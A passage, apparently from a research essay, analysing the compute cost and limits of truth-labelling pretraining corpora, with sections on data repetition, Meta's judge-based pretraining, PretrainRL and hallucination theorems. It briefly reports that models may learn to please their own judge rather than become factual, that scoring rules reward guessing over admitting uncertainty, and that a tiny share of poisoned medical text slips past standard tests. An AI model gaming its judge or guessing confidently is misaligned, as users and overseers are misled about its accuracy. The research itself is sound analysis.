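| 70 billion | 170 | 57 times |

A checker that reads only the page, as a quality classifier does, processes one token per corpus token, so its r is 1. Looking up evidence makes r much larger. If the software checks each claim separately, r is the number of tokens it processes per claim divided by the number of corpus tokens per claim.

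Biographies have about one claim for every six tokens, so an r of 20 leaves only 120 tokens per claim for the instructions, the evidence and the verdict. A checker that reads five short passages might process 1,000 tokens per claim, which makes r about 170. Feldman and colleagues' annotators marked only one fact for every 46 tokens of web text, and at that density the same checker would have an r of about 22. An r of 20 is therefore plausible for ordinary web pages but far too low for an encyclopedia, unless the checker groups related claims as EAVer does.

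The formula leaves out the search engine's computing. It also gives reading and writing the same chip time per token, although chips usually work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time. A checker that reasons at length before each verdict would therefore take more chip time than the table implies.

### Computing time and waiting time

A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 18 days. Labelling the corpus on the same chips would take two hours with the smallest checker in the table, and about 120 days with a 70-billion-parameter checker and an r of 20.

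Those 120 days needn't delay the training run. The checker can label each page independently, so 70,000 chips could finish the labelling in about 17 days. The developer could also start labelling months earlier, since most of the text already exists, or train on the first labelled pages while the checker labels the rest.

Searches can take much longer than computation. A 70-billion-parameter checker with an r of 170 would need only about 16 seconds of computing on one of these chips for a 200-word biography, whereas BAFE took seven minutes. More chips wouldn't help much if the checker spends most of its time waiting for search results.

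Text judged during training can't be labelled in advance, because the model has to write it first and each update changes what the model will write next. If an update takes 10 seconds and judging takes another 20, the run takes three times as long as it would without judging, even if the judge has its own chips. The developer can reduce this delay by judging one batch of text while the model trains on another, but the model then trains on text written by a slightly older version of itself.

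### Using the same labels again

Labels on a corpus can be reused for every model trained on it. If a developer trains models with 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters on the same text, N in the formula becomes their sum, 478 billion. The 70-billion-parameter checker with an r of 20 then uses about as much computing as the three training runs together, compared with 6.7 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter run alone.

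*Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about choosing training data in general. Methods that need a lot of computing are worthwhile only when enough later training uses their results. Otherwise, simple rules or even random selection are a better use of computing.

To make labels reusable, a developer should attach them to positions in the original text instead of to tokens, because the next model may use a different tokenizer. Other companies could also use published labels, though any mistakes in the labels would then affect all of their models.

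Some labels go out of date. "The capital of Kazakhstan is called Astana" was true in 2018, false in 2020 after the government renamed the city Nur-Sultan, and true again from late 2022. Recording the date each label applies to solves part of this problem, because the label "true in 2018" stays correct. But a model that never sees the date could still learn an old fact as a current one.

How quickly labels go out of date probably varies a lot by subject, from almost never for the dates of battles to within weeks for sports records. Suppose that 1 percent of the claims labelled true stop being true each year. After five years, 4.9 percent of those labels would be wrong for a model that treats them as current. That is about as many false claims as the earlier example assumed for an unchecked corpus.

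A developer wouldn't have to relabel everything. The "timeliness" labels described earlier could help find the claims that change, and new pages need labelling only once. If the corpus grows by 10 percent a year and the developer rechecks 5 percent of the old text, the yearly cost is about 15 percent of the original one. The developer may still want to relabel everything when a much better checker becomes available. Saving the evidence with each verdict would let the new checker skip most of the searches.

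### When is selecting data worth the computing?

A developer with a fixed compute budget could use the compute needed for a checker to train the model for longer instead. Yin and Rush (2024) studied this choice for fine-tuning in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. They set a single compute budget to cover both scoring all the candidate examples and training on the chosen ones. They then trained over 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on examples selected by different methods.

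The more powerful methods were almost never the best use of the compute budget. Simpler methods, such as matching words between the candidates and the target task, usually did better because they left nearly all the compute for training.

Yin and Rush estimated how large the trained model must be for two of the compute-heavy selection methods to be worth using. One method runs a language model over each example and scores how well it predicts the text. The trained model must be at least five times the size of the model used for selection. The other method estimates how training on each example would change performance on the target task. It takes about three times as much computing as the first, and the trained model must be ten times the size of the selection model.

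Under those limits, checking can use at most about 7 or 10 percent of the compute needed to train once on all the candidates. The 70-billion-parameter checker with an r of 20 exceeds the lower limit a hundredfold.

That comparison is only a rough guide to truth labels. Yin and Rush tested fine-tuning, not pretraining, with methods that select examples for relevance rather than truth. They also measured success by test scores, which a developer can raise by training for longer. More training on the same text won't necessarily stop a model from repeating a common misconception, so a developer who cares about truth might reasonably pay for labels even if they don't reduce the computing needed for training.

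### What it costs to discard text

If a developer uses the labels to drop false text, the model has fewer distinct tokens to learn from. The developer can keep the training run at its original length by making more than one pass, or epoch, over the remaining text.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to nine billion parameters, to find out how much repeated text is worth. For U distinct tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, they estimated that the training run is worth

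U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. The 15 comes from fitting the formula to their results.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |

Repeating training data a few times raises a model's loss very little. In one comparison, a model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model trained on one pass over 178 billion tokens.

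In the earlier example, 1 percent of claims are false and a third of pages have no errors, so dropping every page with an error would leave 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Three passes over them would be about as useful as 14.4 trillion fresh tokens, a loss of 4 percent. A much stricter filter that kept 2 percent of the text would need 50 passes to reach 15 trillion tokens, and these would be only about as useful as 4.6 trillion fresh tokens.

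Even that may be too optimistic. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that the older formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. In their experiments with up to 16 passes, too much repetition made models worse at predicting new text, and larger models suffered sooner. The simplest version of their formula counts repeated tokens as fresh but adds a penalty to the loss,

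P × R × N / U

where P is a constant fitted to the experiments. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that the loss started to rise when a model repeated its target text too often.

The newer formula gives larger models and fewer passes over the data. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing, it gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one did better on new text, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3 (lower is better). They also found that much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, cut the repetition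 penalty by about 70 percent.

### Should a developer discard text at all?

Training repeatedly on a small amount of good text can work better than training once on a larger, worse collection. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared a web corpus with the tenth of it that a quality classifier scored highest. Ten passes over that tenth gave better results on 22 tests than one pass over the whole corpus, provided they increased weight decay. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found the same pattern with German web pages, and the filtered text still had an advantage after seven passes.

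The result may reverse when a developer has a lot of compute relative to the amount of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after enough passes over it.

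Mohri and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, that using no filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 160,000 times the compute used in the 70-billion-parameter example, so filtering looks sensible for now. Fang and colleagues also expect that repeating a small dataset many times will lose its advantage when text is much scarcer than compute.

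Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order to the corpus. This improved the larger models' predictions, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". False statements are a different problem. Mohri and colleagues give non-factual text that looks high-quality as an example of data that could do harm, and say they didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. But they mainly measured how well models predicted other text, and a model can improve at that by learning popular misconceptions.

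When a developer filters training data by truth labels, the loss of particular facts may matter more than the number of tokens discarded. The checker described earlier, which was right 90 percent of the time, would delete only 14 percent of claims, so the developer could keep the training run at its original length by making about 1.2 passes over the remaining data. But repeating that data wouldn't bring back the rare true facts that the checker had wrongly deleted.

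### Judging a model's own text during pretraining

Meta has tested a way to use a judge inside pretraining, which it calls Self-Improving Pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, applied it to a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. For factuality, it works like this:

1. The model reads the beginning of a document and writes up to 16 different continuations, called rollouts, of 128 tokens each.
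2. GPT-OSS-120B compares each continuation with what the human author wrote next. It gives 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one.
3. The same judge compares the continuations in pairs and chooses the better-written one each time. A continuation's share of wins is added to its factuality score.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring continuation more probable and the lowest-scoring one less probable, using DPO, as Tian and colleagues did for biographies.

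Judging many rollouts takes a lot of computation because the judge compares them in pairs. With k rollouts, the judge gives k factuality verdicts and makes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, a total of 136 judgements for 16 rollouts. The table shows how the results changed. The starting model's average factuality score was 42.3.

| Rollouts | Judgements per document | Average factuality | Writing preferred to the starting model's |
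|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary continued pretraining) | 0 | 44.0 | 49.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 46.2 | 65.2% |
| 4 | 10 | 48.8 | 69.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 56.9 | 83.1% |
| 16 | 136 | 57.6 | 84.0% |

Going from four rollouts to eight raised factuality by 8.1 points. Going from eight to 16 added only 0.7 points and nearly quadrupled the number of judgements, so eight seems to be a much better trade-off.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token prediction. If each judgement involves 1,500 tokens, 136 judgements take roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Ordinary training on a 2,048-token document takes 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP for this model, so the judge alone would need about 120 times as much compute. With eight rollouts, it would need about 30 times as much. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16 rollouts, the ratio would fall to about 2.4, if the same judge were still good enough. The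 model also has to write the rollouts, which takes further compute.

Tan and colleagues tried to reduce the number of judgements by comparing each continuation only with the human one, instead of comparing the continuations with each other as well. With eight rollouts, this cuts the number from 36 to 16. Average factuality fell only from 56.9 to 55.7, but the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's writing fell from 83.1 to 64.2 percent. That might be acceptable to a developer who cared only about factuality, but it would be a poor trade for a general-purpose model.

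Early in pretraining, a developer could leave out the rollouts, because the model's writing is still too poor to be worth judging. Tan and colleagues suggest training at that stage on the human text and on versions of it improved by a stronger model, which may not be much slower than ordinary pretraining. They expect the full method to become more attractive as computing power grows and developers run out of new text.

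### How much more factual did Meta's model become?

The 15-point gain is probably an overestimate. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards and also scored most of the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-OSS-120B scores highly. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge, scores rose by less, from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other.

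The average is also hard to interpret because it mixes scores on such questions with head-to-head comparisons against the starting model. A Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters averaged only 26.3, although it beat the best small model on both versions of TruthfulQA and on the biography test. Its poor results on HaluEval, another set of comparisons, pulled its average down.

The judge's instructions describe the human author's continuation as accurate ground truth and make it the main reference, though they also let the judge use general knowledge. If the travel blog goes on to call Walter Burley Griffin English and the model calls him American, the judge has a reason to mark the correct answer as a hallucination. Its general knowledge might prevent this mistake.

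Judging without that reference is also hard. Tan and colleagues gave two models 200 human-written continuations to judge, with the same instructions but no reference. GPT-OSS-120B found definite hallucinations in 21 percent of them, while GPT-4o found them in 2 percent. Some of the human texts must contain errors, but at least one of those figures must be badly wrong. A reference makes the judge more reliable when the human text is right, but it also makes the judge repeat the author's mistakes when the text is wrong.

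The factuality result also comes from continued pretraining, which started with a model that could already write. Tan and colleagues did train models from scratch, with one rollout per document, but only to make them safer. Their safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5. This result doesn't show that the factuality method would work from the start of training, when a model has learned almost nothing and its rollouts are mostly nonsense.

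A judge also has to check specifically for factual errors. When Tan and colleagues optimised for safety and writing quality, average factuality was 38.0, lower than the 40.8 from ordinary training on the same corpus.

### Training against likely wrong answers

A developer can avoid needing a judge by starting from facts it already has. Liu, Lv and colleagues did this at Alibaba in *PretrainRL* (2026), with three-part facts such as (Paris, capital of, France).

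A model can get a rare fact wrong even when its training data states it correctly. If a corpus says a thousand times that one brand's shoes are red and once that another brand's are blue, the model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. Labelling the rare sentence as true wouldn't solve this by itself.

In their PretrainRL method, Liu and colleagues had the model generate its most probable answers to each type of question and kept the 20 most common wrong ones. For each question, they paired the right answer with five wrong answers from that list. They then trained the model with both DPO, to make the right answer more probable relative to the wrong ones, and the ordinary next-token loss on the right answer. They needed both because DPO alone mostly made wrong answers less probable and lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 13.1 to 9.7 percent.

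These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and places:

| Model | Before | Ordinary training on the same facts | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 19.4% | | 63.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

For the two smaller Qwen models, most of the gain came from training on the facts alone, and the wrong answers added another 8 to 10 points. Llama 3 unexpectedly got worse with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for every method, so choosing them separately for each method might have narrowed the gap.

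PretrainRL takes little time and compute because the labels come with the data. All the training ran on eight H800 chips, and the model itself generated the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also showed that they could save time by sampling 1,000 questions per type, which gave nearly the same list of common mistakes as a much larger set. But the method needs a database of correct facts, and building one from 15 trillion tokens of prose would still require finding and checking the claims in the text.

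Liu and colleagues trained models on about 13,000 PopQA questions and seem to have tested them on the same facts. The scores therefore show that the models memorised those facts, not that they became more reliable about anything else.

Despite its name, PretrainRL used continued training, as Meta's factuality experiment did. Liu and colleagues argue that models absorb facts more easily before post-training, but their evidence is modest. The four-billion-parameter model gained 24.6 points on PopQA if it had not been post-trained and 22.5 if it had.

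The side effects on the four-billion-parameter model were mixed. Its score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score on MATH, a harder mathematics test, rose from 14.5 to 17.2. Losing almost six points on reasoning would matter to most developers, although Liu and colleagues describe the overall effect as no noticeable decline.

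## Would a fully labelled corpus produce a truthful model?

A model trained on a perfectly labelled corpus would probably repeat far fewer falsehoods, but it would still make some up. Language models write false statements mainly because they copy mistakes from their training text and because they guess where that text has too little information. Truth labels could prevent most of the copying but would reduce guessing much less, because labelling existing sentences adds no information about facts that nobody wrote down.

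### Falsehoods that models copy

Researchers call copied mistakes "imitative falsehoods", a term from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This fits how pretraining works, because a larger model is better at predicting text, including text that repeats a popular myth.

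TruthfulQA is now mainly useful for comparing small models. Its questions and answers have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did not include it among the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Small models still do poorly on it. The Llama 3.1 model that Amatya and colleagues tested in 2026 got only 41.6 percent of the questions right before any factuality training.

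Very small amounts of false text can change a model's answers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. These models still did as well on standard medical tests as models trained without the misinformation, so the tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

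Even a tiny share of false text can matter, because a model's answer to a question depends mostly on the training text about that subject. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss an obscure question and 700 of them repeat the same mistake. At 1,000 tokens a page, those 700 pages are about one part in 21 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but a model that matches the frequencies in its training text will still repeat the mistake about 70 percent of the time.

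A checker's average accuracy is a poor guide to how truthful the model will be. If the errors it misses are scattered across many facts, the model will still be trained mostly on the correct version of each, but if they all repeat a few popular misconceptions, the model will learn those almost as well as it would have without the labels.

Labels would also improve a finished assistant less than a freshly pretrained model. OpenAI points out that later training already reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in a model's answers.

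### Why error-free text still leads to errors

With perfect labels, a developer could delete every false statement before pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on the remaining text will still produce errors if it predicts that text well.

Their proof compares writing with a task that sounds easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They call this the Is-It-Valid problem and set it up as follows:

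1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors.
2. Build a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid, and half are random picks from E.
3. Use the language model as a classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

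The model's error rate when it writes is then at least

2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the source text.

For example, a source might state the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. A model's training text includes 800 of these birthdays. It mentions the other 200 people but not their birthdays, so the model spreads its probability for each of them evenly over 365 dates. Pairing each of the 1,000 people with each date gives 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors.

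As a classifier, the model accepts the 800 birthdays it has seen and rejects everything else. It therefore rejects a fifth of the valid statements and accepts none of the errors. Valid statements are half the test, so its Is-It-Valid error rate is 10 percent. The model gives the accepted statements a total probability of 0.8, and they make up 0.8 of the source, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 10 percent minus 0.3 percent, or 19.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent, because it writes about the 200 people whose birthdays it has not seen a fifth of the time and nearly always guesses the wrong date.

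### Models that avoid the bound

A model makes no errors if it only recites error-free training text or if it answers "I don't know" to everything. Both kinds of model are consistent with the result because their poor calibration makes δ large enough to cancel the bound. The table compares them with the guessing model. The loss is the average on new text from the same source, assuming that this text never includes "I don't know".

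| Model | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the 200 missing birthdays | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.09 |
| Recites the 800 birthdays it has seen | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | infinite |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 1 | 0% | 0% | infinite |
| Knows all 1,000 birthdays | 0 | 0% | 0% | 6.91 |

A model that only recites statements it has seen gets an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to the 200 true statements it hasn't seen. A compromise would be to write about the people in those 200 statements only 1 percent of the time. This would cut the error rate to about 1 percent but raise the loss from 8.09 to 8.52. Next-token training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model back towards guessing.

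Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. If the model assigns too much or too little total probability to the accepted statements, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the loss. A model that has minimised its loss should therefore have a δ near zero, as long as it is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

Only the model in the last row is both well calibrated and free of errors, but it must have learned every birthday. Doing the same for real text would take far more data than anyone has.

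Including more admissions of ignorance in the corpus doesn't fix this either, because the proof still holds when the training text contains many of them. "I don't know" on a web page reflects what its author didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model failed to learn. If a tenth of the answers about birthdays are "I don't know", a well-calibrated model will also say so about a tenth of the time, but not necessarily about the people whose birthdays it failed to learn.

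### Facts that appear only once

A developer can estimate how often the birthdays missing from a real corpus would come up, even without being able to count them. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose a corpus states birthdays 10 million times, and 2 million people have their birthday stated only once. Then about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus.

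Kalai and colleagues use this share, the singleton rate s, to estimate how often a pretrained model will hallucinate. If the corpus has N statements of this kind and each question has m possible wrong answers, then with at least 99 percent probability the error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises the result this way: if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is only approximate. With 364 wrong answers for each birthday and no calibration error, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9 percent for a billion training statements but only 7.7 percent for a million. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about the share of facts that appear once, so the estimate is not far above what is achievable.

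The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. A good enough model could memorise all of them and, by the theorem, would still make errors about people whose birthdays it never saw.

The result applies only to arbitrary facts, where the right answer to one question gives no clue to another. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the capitals all appear many times. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn. Models have often invented titles of books and articles, even though most real titles appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Truth labels wouldn't help, as the corpus already has the right titles.

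Collecting more text may not help much with rare facts, because in word frequencies and many similar kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

Truth labels could even make guessing worse if the developer uses them to drop whole pages. In an earlier example, dropping every page with an error left a third of the corpus. If the surviving pages were a random third, a fact that appeared on two pages would have a 44 percent chance of disappearing and a 44 percent chance of appearing only once. Tagging individual false statements, or ignoring the loss on them, would avoid most of this damage.

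### The earlier theorem and its conditions

The argument about facts seen once builds on an earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considers a model that writes documents without a prompt. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is who ate what for lunch, and when, where and why. If half of the posts about lunch in the training data report a meal that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

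The theorem has several conditions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all of these facts are true.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- No unseen statement is much more likely to be true, or to come up, than the others.

"Calibrated" here refers to facts rather than tokens, which matters because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Among the pieces of information that the model writes with a given probability, the average frequency in real text should match that probability.

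With at least 99 percent probability, the hallucination rate is then at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. For lunches, the third term is tiny because there are so many combinations of people, foods and places. But each birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the formula guarantees nothing. The 2026 version replaces that term with 2/m, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. It also covers questions and allows the model to answer "I don't know".

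### How far does the argument reach?

*Innovation* (2026) examines how the earlier theorem depends on its assumptions. One version assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It multiplies the third term of the 2023 formula by n, the number of documents, so the guaranteed minimum error rate eventually falls to zero as the corpus grows. This might suggest that a large enough corpus would prevent hallucinations. With a billion documents, falsehoods would have to outnumber facts by more than 300 billion to one for the theorem to guarantee any errors.

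Kalai and Vempala remove the dependence on n by also assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to come up in future text. This assumption is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but less reasonable for most of history or science, where some unseen facts are much easier to guess than others. A model that can work out a missing fact from related ones doesn't have to hallucinate about it.

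The newer paper has limits too. It counts a long biography as an error whether one date is wrong or the whole thing is. It also sorts answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", although people often express uncertainty by hedging or leaving out a doubtful detail.

Neither theorem implies that a finished assistant must hallucinate, and this is their most important limit. OpenAI describes a simple program that could avoid hallucinating by answering questions from a database, using a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise saying "I don't know". Later training can also make a model more truthful while making it less well calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

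Kalai and colleagues report that other researchers' follow-up experiments largely support the link between hallucinations, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data. The theory is therefore good evidence that cleaning the pretraining corpus isn't enough, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular assistant will be wrong.

### What would labelled false examples add?

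So far, the developer has used the labels only to remove false text. A labelled corpus would also contain a large collection of statements marked as false, which ordinary pretraining data lacks. The Is-It-Valid problem shows why this collection could be useful. Its classifier is tested on both valid statements and errors, but pretraining on clean text provides only valid statements.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses mathematically whether a detector can learn to recognise hallucinations from labelled statements. It finds that a detector trained only on true statements typically can't do so reliably, because it can't distinguish false statements from true ones missing from its examples. Adding labelled false statements makes detection possible for a very wide class of cases.

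That is one of the better theoretical arguments for labelling a corpus instead of only cleaning it. However, the paper leaves open how many false examples a detector needs and whether the method still works when some labels are wrong, and both questions are crucial in practice. With the 90 percent checker from earlier, only 32 percent of "false" labels were right, so most of the detector's "false" examples would be true statements.

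False examples can teach a model which kinds of claim are often wrong, but they help much less with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. One true statement gives a person's birthday, while a date correctly labelled as false rules out only that date and leaves 364. Even after 100 different wrong dates with accurate labels, 265 would remain, and the model's best guess would still be wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

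Labels can't supply facts that are missing from the corpus. OpenAI gives the example of predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which would produce errors however advanced the algorithm. Labelling every training photograph correctly wouldn't reveal a new pet's birthday. To avoid errors, the model needs either new information, such as a record it can look up, or an incentive to abstain.

Source tags have the same limit. Bengio's truthification pipeline might help a model judge the claims people made, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

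### Scoring that rewards admitting uncertainty

Most tests of language models give developers little reason to teach the models to say "I don't know". A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for not answering.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

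They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the ordinary test in large part because it declined to guess.

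The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent.

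Many school exams have long penalised errors. The newer suggestion is to tell the model the penalty, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of creating another hallucination test. The same model can then take the test with several penalties. This would reveal the problem with a model like KnowRL's, which had mostly stopped answering, because it would score close to zero when instructed to guess.

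Kalai and colleagues tried this with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers, and declined to respond if they disagreed. When errors carried no penalty, it chose the better answer instead of declining. The table shows the scores without and with this check.

| Model | Usual accuracy score | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
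| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced the number of wrong answers from all four models. It lowered their scores under the usual scoring but raised them when the scoring included a stated penalty, so a developer choosing by test score would keep the check only with the penalty.

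Stating the penalty didn't stop the models from guessing on many questions they should have declined. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which version looks better, but not that developers would train more truthful models if leaderboards adopted that rule. Users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so a model that follows explicit penalties might still guess too often in ordinary conversations. Search can supply some missing facts, but the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.

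Penalties also work poorly against mistakes copied from the training text. If a myth dominates that text, a model may be 95 percent confident in it and will answer even when an error loses 9 points. The low score can help correct the model only if the answer key is right and the developer uses the result in training. The developer is then still buying truth labels, but for the model's answers instead of its corpus.
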